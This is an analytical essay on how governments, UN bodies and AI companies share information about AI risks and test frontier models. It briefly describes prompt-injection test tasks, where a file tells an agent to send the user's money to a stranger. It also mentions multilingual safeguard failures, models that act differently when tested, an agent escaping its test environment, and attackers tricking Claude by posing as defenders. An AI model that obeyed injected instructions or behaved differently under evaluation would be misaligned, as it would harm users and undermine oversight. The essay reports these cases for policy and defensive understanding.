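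For the Paris summit of February 2025, the members tested whether safeguards hold in other languages. Singapore and Japan led this part of the testing. It covered Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, ranging from English and French to Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The testers translated 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, which produced more than 6,000 new prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, with results within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. In Kiswahili, Malay and several other languages, a model sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

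A third model graded the answers, and native speakers checked its verdicts. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the speakers disagreed with the model more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. The rate was 15.0% for Telugu and 18.9% for Japanese, so the disagreement was not confined to languages with little training data. The human verdicts weren't fully reliable either, because some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again and most languages had few reviewers.

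Britain led a separate cybersecurity part, which used Mistral Large. The British team ran 40 hacking tasks in English and Korean, ten times in each language, for 800 attempts. It also ran 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark ten times each, for 130,000 runs. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the summary that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes published in Paris, describes the lessons about method but gives no scores for these runs.

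The largest exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, with access to about 1,200 simulated tools such as file readers and payment functions. In one kind of task, the agent had to read a file that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes datasets with a total of 158 distinct tasks, so most of the 1,500 are translations.

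The agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with highest pass rates of about 99% in the earlier exercise. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, if it could not get its tools to work, so these figures do not mean that the agents did harm in most of the tasks.

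Grading was harder too. The two models used as judges disagreed with the human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the humans because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. Adan and colleagues found that disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most risk categories. The annotators could see the judges' verdicts, so people grading without seeing them might have disagreed more often.

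In the cybersecurity part, the British, Australian and EU teams gave two open models ten attempts at each task. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes. Raising the randomness of the output made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. The agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate what they could do.

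The United States took little part after the pilot. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, does not list it as a participant in the February exercise, and neither do Vij and colleagues, but the Paris summary credits American experts with input on the cybersecurity analysis. No published account names the United States as a participant in the July exercise. None of these documents gives a reason. The change of administration in January 2025 may explain it, but the United States remained a member and hosted the San Diego meeting that December.

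The remaining members shared the work unequally. In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the July exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring rules. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any exercise, though they can't tell whether either wanted to.

These exercises are better evidence that friendly governments can work together than that they share secrets. None of the reports mentions an unreleased model, most of the tests were public, and the results are online. But the exercises make a secret exchange more useful, because an institute that knows how its partner sets up a test can interpret the partner's results.

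### How Britain tests American models

The UK AI Security Institute does the more sensitive work with individual American companies. Under voluntary agreements, developers give the institute access to models before release, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to demand a model and relies on the companies' goodwill.

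The first published example dates from October 2024. The American and British institutes each tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for biological, cyber and software abilities and the strength of its safeguards. They gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published results four weeks later. However, only the American results on biology appeared, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024).

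The institute still publishes some headline results. In April 2026 it reported that the Mythos preview was the first model to finish its 32-step simulated attack on a network, in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The public learns from such a result that a model finished an attack, but the developer needs to know how it did so. Two months later the institute was one of several groups that tried to break the safeguards of a new model, Fable 5. The groups spent thousands of hours on this in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

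On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the British institute. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to a Financial Times report that TNW cites. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. The institute wrote in a letter that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had access. By 25 September the company had declined to submit a second model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

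Politico reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British testers until American officials had tested them. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would resume testing the most powerful models before release and was already evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list all the models, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them.

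NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes a lobbying effort behind this reversal, including a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. When reporters asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Apparently no law had changed in either country when the institute lost its access or when it regained it.

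### Which allies could use Mythos

In April 2026, few allied governments could test Mythos for dangerous capabilities or use it to find security flaws in their own software. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency had talked to Anthropic and learned something about how the model worked, but had no access for testing, according to The Decoder, a German technology site. The EU's AI Office would not say whether it had access.

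In June Anthropic widened the group to about 200 organisations, the Australian magazine Information Age reported. The company did not name the new countries, but according to a Financial Times list repeated by Business Today, they included Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, India, Switzerland and seven members of the EU. NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and companies such as Samsung also received access. India and Switzerland are not American allies. Anthropic said it was looking for industries mostly missing from its first group, such as power, water and healthcare, and for vendors whose code many other organisations use. It seems to have chosen organisations for their usefulness to defenders at least as much as for their countries' alliances.

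On 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not comply without cutting off everyone, so it disabled both models for all customers that day. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq.

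Anthropic said that the letter cited national security without giving details. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said it had reviewed a demonstration, which found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. This account comes from a company that wanted its product back on sale, and the government has not published its own evidence.

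The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert and Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), though TNW dates the lifting of the controls on Fable 5 to July. Allied organisations could probably keep using the Mythos preview they had received earlier in June, because the order did not name it and Anthropic said its other models would stay available.

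As Anthropic describes it, the order made no exception for allies, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to build on alliances. It applied equally to a British tester, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic and a Chinese intelligence officer, because all were foreign nationals. To protect the lead while still sharing with allies, an official would have needed a list of approved partners, and there is no sign that the department had one ready.

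ENISA's experience is a milder example of the usual result. It began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

### Passing on an ally's secrets

Governments classify information according to how much damage its disclosure would do, and show it only to people who have passed vetting and need it for their work. When a government shares classified information with another, it usually adds originator control, which means the recipient may not pass the information on, publish it or lower its classification without the consent of the government that produced it. NATO applies this rule to what its members contribute, as do the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

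Suppose American testers discover that an unreleased model can disable one type of industrial controller. They classify the finding and send it to the British government. A British official knows that the same controller runs water pumps in Kenya. Although Kenya belongs to the International Network, the official has to ask the US government before warning the Kenyans. The US government can refuse or take a week to answer. The manufacturer may be a German firm that employs nobody with the right clearance. If the British add a classified finding of their own to the report, both governments have to agree before anyone else can read it.

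Without this rule, however, the British might never have received the report. An American agency would have to consider everyone the British might tell, so it would share less. Intelligence services reduce the delay by writing two versions. The full report goes above a "tear line", and a short text that the recipient may pass on freely goes below it. In this case, the lower text could say that the controller has a serious flaw and that operators should disconnect it from the internet, without mentioning an AI model.

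Companies that let a government test an unreleased product impose a similar restriction by deciding who else may have access. A British tester who wants to compare results with a Japanese colleague may therefore need permission from both Anthropic and the US government.

Allies' public documents on AI threats are more general than the reports they keep secret. In April 2024 the American National Security Agency and partner agencies from across the Five Eyes alliance issued *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which explains how organisations can protect the AI systems they run from theft and tampering. The British and American cyber agencies led earlier guidelines on secure AI development in November 2023, which agencies from Chile and Nigeria also endorsed. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 lists hostile uses of AI, such as disinformation, among the dangers members should prepare for.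 These documents are useful to network operators, but they contain no warnings of particular attacks or descriptions of what new models can do.

### China's absence and Washington's veto

An exchange limited to allies leaves out China, the second-largest source of notable models. If an agent from a Chinese laboratory got into a Canadian power grid, no member of the exchange could say whether it was an accident.

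Supporters can reply that the incident channel between Washington and Beijing exists for that purpose, and that the United States can send China a short notice while sending Britain a full test report. This is a reasonable answer, but it means the allies-only rule would no longer cover incident notices. The rule would apply only to sensitive test results, where the case for it is much stronger.

A lead over China also does not protect against accidents in the leading country. Intelligence allies can share only what their own governments know. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes but still waited a long time for OpenAI's notice about the Medicare breach.

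The other objection is that allies depend on Washington, and the events of June and September support it. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, argued after the Mythos 5.1 decision that Washington increasingly treats its AI lead as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious", according to TNW. Washington could see a network of foreign institutes that need early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

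Britain has something to offer in return. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, says the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, the United States also loses when it keeps British testers out, because they may find faults that American testers miss. That gives Britain some bargaining power, which may be one reason the September restriction lasted only a few weeks. Kenya and Canada have no documented record of running the models in the joint tests, so they have less to bargain with.

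The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wants governments to make independent safety testing mandatory. A British law could stop a company from selling an untested model in Britain, but it could not make the US government approve the export of an unreleased one. Under an order like June's, the company would have to keep the model off the British market, and British defenders would lose the tool as well as the test results. An exemption for named allied institutes, written into American export rules in advance, would address the problem more directly. News accounts of the October reversal mention conversations between the two governments but no written exemption.

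Britain is also seeking agreement beyond the alliance. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards on frontier AI, and he plans to make this the main subject of its G20 presidency, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Trump has said he will resist attempts to rein in the technology, so Britain, the ally with the closest access to American models, may soon be arguing with Washington about who else should have a say.

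## The case for exchange open to all states

Most governments have less say in AI than Britain does, because they have no frontier developer to question and no testers whose work developers value. People who favour exchange open to all states begin with the needs of these governments. Over a billion people now use conversational AI every week, and a hospital in Nairobi can buy the same model as one in Boston. If the model has a dangerous fault, the Kenyan health ministry needs to know about it just as much as its American counterpart does, but has fewer ways to find out.

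In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries had 10%, according to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts. The panel also cites a count by the UN's trade and development agency, which found that 118 countries take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. Most of them are in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in July that AI was too consequential for a few to shape, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

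Some dangers are greater in these countries or take a form that developers rarely see. The panel notes that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data, and that safeguards may not fit local habits. A scam in East Africa, for example, might run through mobile money accounts. In Tigrinya, a language spoken by seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A nurse who speaks Tigrinya would see that error at once, but a laboratory in California is unlikely to find it by itself. States without frontier developers therefore have information to give as well as to receive, and an exchange limited to the countries that build the models would miss it.

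Open exchange could also make warnings easier to believe. Suppose the British institute reports that a popular Chinese model helps beginners write malicious code. Officials in Jakarta may suspect a commercial motive, since Britain depends on American companies for access to models and belongs to a network that Washington uses to promote American values. A Chinese warning about an American model would meet the same suspicion. The Indonesians could more easily accept the finding from people their own government had helped appoint.

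The UN panel comes closest to an exchange open to all states. According to the United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), the panel's members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in an open call. Two are American and two Chinese, and others come from Russia, Iran, Nigeria, Brazil and the Philippines. Each has promised not to take instructions from any government. Secretary-General António Guterres described their work as "drawn from every region, and available to every government", according to *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation* from Kenya's Capital FM.

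### How a finding reaches the International AI Safety Report

The oldest of the open mechanisms is the International AI Safety Report, a scientific report on advanced AI produced outside the UN. Governments asked for it at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and the first edition appeared in January 2025. Over 100 experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The British government commissioned the work, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat. Anyone can read the report, but fewer than a sixth of the world's states nominated an adviser.

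The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (3 February 2026) found that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. It also found that several companies had strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models would help beginners develop biological weapons. A government without its own testers can learn a lot from these findings, though the report makes no policy recommendations.

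In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' systems. The company investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts, and told the victims and the authorities. On 13 November it published an account that blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. From that day the Safety Report could use the case without needing anything more from Anthropic, and could assess it alongside other published evidence on AI and cyberattacks. Bengio cited it as an example when he spoke to Transformer for *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) for the report's launch in February, about four and a half months after Anthropic noticed the attack and less than three months after it published its account.

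The delay was short for a scientific survey, and it did no harm to the victims because Anthropic had told them directly in September. The Safety Report added a judgement of how the case fits with others, which a minister can use when deciding how much to spend on defence.

Other findings take longer to spread. The UN panel cites the same Anthropic account in its July 2026 report, more than seven months after Anthropic published it. The panel also cites a March 2025 study by METR, an American research group that measures how long a task an AI agent can complete. The panel writes that the length of certain software tasks agents can complete has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it would have doubled at least twice between the METR study and the panel's report.

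The Safety Report published an interim update in October 2025, explaining that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report. Even so, the February 2026 edition predates Claude Mythos and the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal, so a health minister who wants to know about either in December 2026 has to look elsewhere.

### The UN panel and the Dialogue

The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting that any member state can attend and at which the panel presents its findings. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI, so the panel does not cover autonomous weapons or the military aspects of chemical and biological risks.

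The panel worked fast by UN standards. Its members began three-year terms in February 2026, first met in March and released a preliminary report on 1 July. By then they had held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The UN's office for digital technologies coordinates the secretariat. The report credits about 20 people with support, including three editors from the UN's university and rapporteurs from other UN bodies. It also names four donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and says the panel could not have done its work without them, but it does not give amounts. So a body that speaks for every region depends on three fairly rich governments and a private fund. I think this is a weakness in the panel's funding more than in its judgement, since nothing suggests that the donors influenced the text.

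The panel's most useful point for this dispute is that developers design most safety tests of their own models, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel also describes a dilemma in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. More detailed work should follow in short thematic briefs and in an annual report before the next Dialogue.

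The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the choice of two small countries as an effort to move the discussion away from the Western states that usually dominate it.

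The chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September, two months after the meeting. It records broad agreement that AI could help development, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can benefit. The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. A government that learned of a dangerous fault the day after the Geneva meeting would have had to wait ten months to raise it at the next one.

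The governments in Geneva also wanted different things from the exchange. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three lawyers on EJIL: Talk!, compares the national statements and finds that the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, whereas the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights. The article argues that access to AI was the only theme on which the meeting could deliver commitments.

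This weakens the case a little, because its supporters argue from the risks that poorer states bear, while those states' governments mostly asked for the technology and the means to use it. Sharing warnings is compatible with those requests, since a country needs trained staff before it can act on a warning. However, a forum that follows its members' priorities will probably spend more time on data centres than on incident notices. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that incident sharing did come up that summer at talks among advanced economies, which France also opened to India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt.

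### China's organisation in Shanghai

China offers a third forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It aims to promote international cooperation and global governance and to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

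WAICO's founders include 12 Asian and 10 African countries, along with Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia, according to the news site Arab48. Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Indonesia are among the Asian members. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. Guterres, who attended the signing, said at the conference that followed, "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

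At the same conference, Xi Jinping promised 5,000 places in AI training and seminars for developing countries, and cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). These promises are close to what governments had put first in their submissions to the UN, and may explain WAICO's appeal better than views about safety do.

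The signing made WAICO more than a proposal, but there is little evidence yet that it is operating. As of early December, no public report gives its budget or staff, or shows that it has tested a model, published an assessment or sent a warning.

### No right to know and no duty to warn

No published document gives any of these bodies a right to confidential information. Under the resolution, the UN panel is to synthesise and analyse "existing research". The Safety Report is also a synthesis of evidence. Those working on either can ask a company for its unpublished test results, but the company can refuse. The Dialogue is a place for governments to exchange good practice. WAICO's stated aims are too general to show whether its members will share confidential information, but nothing in them obliges Chinese laboratories to show anything to Laos or Pakistan.

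None of them has a published duty to warn, either. For example, a member of the UN panel who also advises a developer under a confidentiality agreement might learn in October that an unreleased AI agent has entered a port authority's network in West Africa. The panel cannot use the information until somebody publishes it. The member may feel obliged to warn the port, but the panel's mandate does not require it, and the confidentiality agreement may forbid it. If the developer publishes an account in January, the case could appear in the panel's report in May.

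Synthesis is still useful because an official in a small ministry could not read several hundred studies and judge which to trust. A summary by people from many countries spares all such officials that work. But it does little for states that have no other source. Britain and the United States can read the Safety Report and also test models before release, while a government with no access of its own may get little beyond the public synthesis.

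### Washington's objection

In September 2025 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The United States had let the resolution on the panel and the Dialogue pass by consensus a month earlier, but in February 2026 it voted against appointing the panel's 40 members, and only Paraguay joined it. Kratsios's later warning about the talks with China rested on the same opposition to international control.

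A defender of this position can point out that American companies build most of the leading models, so a global regulator would mainly regulate Americans, under rules voted on by countries that build none. Rules that 163 delegations must agree on would also arrive late and be hard to change once the technology had moved on. American officials would have little reason to trust that China would apply the rules to its own laboratories.

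The suspicion that the panel and the Dialogue could lead to regulation has some basis, although neither regulates anyone. Guterres called for a global governance mechanism at the opening of the Geneva meeting. Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, hoped the Dialogue would spark "AI's San Francisco moment", according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Governments signed the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945. An American official may reasonably conclude from these remarks that some participants regard the scientific report as a first step toward regulation.

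People who do not share Washington's view of regulation also worry about speed. Joris de Mooij supports the Dialogue, but he writes in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that its inclusiveness, the source of its legitimacy, also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. He expects that what happens in the months between sessions will determine whether wide participation leads to common understanding.

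WAICO also raises the worry that an open body may serve one power's diplomacy. China proposed it and hosts it, and Xi called it a major move by China to answer the call of the Global South. In the same speech he opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI, a complaint Beijing also makes about American chip controls. A country that joins for the training places may end up supporting China in that dispute. Beijing could reduce the suspicion by giving the other members something it would benefit from keeping to itself, such as the results of Chinese developers' pre-release tests.

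The Safety Report is open to a milder version of the same charge, since Britain pays for it and houses its staff. But the experts control the text, and anyone can check the published sources behind it. WAICO has not yet published work that outsiders could check this way.

### Assessment without a regulator

Supporters of the scientific bodies reply that governments can use the same assessment without accepting a common regulator. The UN panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, describe its report as a common baseline that governments everywhere can draw on, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The panel may not prescribe policy, so each government decides for itself how to respond. If the panel reported that a model's safeguard fails in Swahili, the United States could do nothing while Kenya told its hospitals to stop using the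 model.

This is a good reply to the objection about regulation, especially for the Safety Report, which isn't tied to any negotiation. It works less well for the UN panel, because the same resolution created both the panel and the political meeting that receives its findings. Two American scientists serve on the panel, so American expertise can contribute without the US government's support, but the panel would learn more if the government encouraged American companies to answer questions.

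The reply also depends on the bodies having little power. A panel that could demand unpublished test results would help poorer states much more, but the US government would resist it much more strongly. This is even more true of proposals for an international AI laboratory.

The need for secrecy also limits what an open exchange can share. Information sent to 193 governments is effectively public, and some of those governments employ hackers, so the exchange can't include the exact prompt that defeats a safeguard or the details of an unrepaired flaw. It can still tell operators what to disconnect without explaining how the attack works, as intelligence services do in the "tear line" text they write for wider release.

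States already accept duties to notify others of disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents, so a duty to send short warnings about AI risks would not be a new kind of obligation. It would require a contact point in each country and an agreed threshold for reporting, but no inspectors and no power to license models. The UN could pass a warning to every government within an hour of receiving it, but in most cases the AI company would not yet have reported the facts.

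## The case for exchange between companies

If a criminal group uses a chatbot to plan a break-in at a hospital, the company that runs the chatbot can see the requests as they arrive. The hospital may see nothing until the attack begins, and its government may not hear of it until weeks later. The case for exchange between companies rests on this head start. An engineer at one developer can warn an engineer at another the same afternoon, without waiting for two governments to agree on a reporting threshold or name a duty officer.

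When one AI developer discovers misuse, other developers have good reason to want to hear about it. A group that loses its account at one company can quickly open one at a rival, and a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards sometimes defeats another's. Borders are also less of an obstacle for companies, since a developer in California can close an account that someone opened in Lagos or Minsk.

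Security firms that compete for the same customers already warn each other in this way, many of them through the Cyber Threat Alliance, a membership organisation described in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The security industry agreed years ago on how to describe a threat so that a computer can act on it, an advantage that AI developers lack.

### From one network's alarm to another's firewall

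Much of this exchange relies on two open standards. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a format for describing a threat. TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a set of rules for sending that description between computers.

Suppose at 09:00 a bank in Frankfurt notices one of its computers contacting an unfamiliar server every ten minutes. An analyst finds malicious software on the computer and confirms that it takes commands from that server. The bank's security software then produces a type of STIX record called an indicator, which is a short text file with labelled fields. The indicator must include an identifier, the times it was created and last changed, a pattern to look for (here, any connection to the server's address), the language the pattern is written in, and the time from which the indicator is valid. The bank can add an expiry time,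 a confidence level and a label specifying how widely recipients may share the record. It can also link the indicator to records that describe the malicious software or the group behind it.

The bank uploads the record to a TAXII server run by its sharing group. At 09:20 a computer at a hospital in Lyon downloads everything new since its last visit, including the record. It checks that the bank's confidence in the record is high enough and adds the address to the hospital's firewall. If the same malicious software is already inside the hospital, it can no longer reach its controllers. The hospital can send back a "sighting" to let the other members know that the attacker has also appeared in Lyon.

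Nobody at the hospital had to read anything, but automation spreads mistakes just as quickly. If the attacker was renting space on a machine that also hosts a thousand ordinary websites, every subscriber that blocks the machine's address loses access to those websites too. Careful recipients therefore let their software act on some records and send the rest to a person for review.

### What a record of AI misuse would contain

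AI developers could use the same format for some of what they see, such as the network addresses of abusive customers or the servers that receive stolen data. The rest would need new fields. A useful record would include the model and its version, what the customer was trying to do, which safeguard failed, what tools the model had, and how sure the developer is. If an agent did something dangerous without an attacker, the record would resemble a full incident notice more closely, but it should also include how often the agent did the same thing when the developer repeated the run.

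STIX lets users define extra fields, so the format is less of a problem than the pattern. A firewall can compare two network addresses and get a definite answer, but a harmful request has no fixed form. A criminal and a consultant hired by a company may use the same words to ask a model to look for weaknesses in the company's network. An attacker whose prompt stops working can rephrase it, translate it or split it into innocent-looking questions. Developers catch many harmful requests with classifiers, which are models trained to recognise them, but one company's classifier may flag what another company allows.

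Dangerous behaviour is even harder to reduce to a pattern. If an OpenAI agent escapes its test environment, Google has no address to block. Its engineers can check whether their own environment has the same vulnerability and give their own model the same task, which takes skilled people and probably several days.

There seems to be no widely used indicator for AI misuse or dangerous behaviour, and if the industry agrees on one, it may cover only the traces that AI misuse shares with ordinary hacking. The American research organisation MITRE publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of known techniques for attacking AI systems. It gives companies common names for what they see, but software can't block an attack from its name alone. For now, developers mostly have to send each other explanations that a person must read. This slows the exchange and limits its size, because people stop reading when there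 is too much.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, all members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of frontier models, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

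The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". A vulnerability might be a jailbreak, or a way to corrupt a model by planting bad examples in its training data. Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, and a notice can include indicators and the likely culprit. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

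Recipients may use what they learn only for listed purposes, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). They may improve their safeguards, test their models, look for intruders, repair their own weaknesses, and generate artificial training data to close a known safety gap. Meta could therefore train its model to resist a jailbreak that Anthropic had reported, but could not use the report to make the model a better programmer. In practice the two uses may be hard to separate, and outsiders can't see how the members would settle a dispute. A comment on an online forum, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

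When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Frontier Model Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had used the arrangement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to write guidance and build test data for dual-use prompts, such as a question about a virus that a medical student or a terrorist might ask.

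By May the Forum was claiming "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms. This is credible, since a company can test a jailbreak on its own model within minutes of receiving it from a rival. But none of the Forum's published updates gives the number of warnings, a dated example, or the usual time between a detection and a notice. The updates show that the companies exchange information, but not whether they do it fast enough to count as real time.

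All six members are American. No Chinese developer belongs, including Alibaba, which released more notable models than Anthropic in 2025. The Forum has announced a trial with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, but has not named any of them. So the exchange crosses borders mainly because the members have customers and staff abroad.

Chinese companies have shown some interest in the idea. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to "work toward information sharing". Eight months later the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its export blacklist, so American companies need a licence to send it controlled technology. A lawyer at a Forum member would now hesitate to approve sending Zhipu even a fairly harmless technical report.

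### Distillation

The exchange between companies that outsiders know most about is directed against distillation by Chinese developers. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually to get similar abilities at much lower cost. Companies often distill their own models, but the dispute is about developers who distill a rival's model in breach of the rival's terms.

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share signs of such copying. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Two months earlier, Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities in this way.

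If a developer spreads its questions over many accounts at three companies, they may look like ordinary traffic to each company. Sharing information should help, because the pattern may appear only when the companies compare records.

The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, gave Congress a security argument for stopping unauthorised distillation. Distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, he explained in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), so a state could use the copy for attacks, and so could anyone else if the developer releases it openly. The argument is sound, but the companies also have a lot of money at stake. American officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs the laboratories billions of dollars in profit every year. A company that shares information about distillation is protecting its own revenue, so its willingness to share is weak evidence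 that it would also share information against its own interests.

Covering distillation also makes it harder to invite Chinese developers, because explaining how to recognise it would show the accused companies how to avoid being caught. A separate, much narrower exchange might still work, perhaps limited to the addresses and payment fraud of criminals who abuse both American and Chinese models. It would reveal almost nothing about how either side builds its models. But it would exclude the most serious cases, because no American company would warn a Chinese one about hackers it believed to be working for Beijing.

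### GTG-1002, from detection to publication

Anthropic faced such hackers in September 2025, in the espionage campaign that later appeared in the International AI Safety Report. According to Anthropic, the group, which it calls GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for only a few decisions in each operation. The hackers got Claude to do this by claiming that they were testing their clients' defences.

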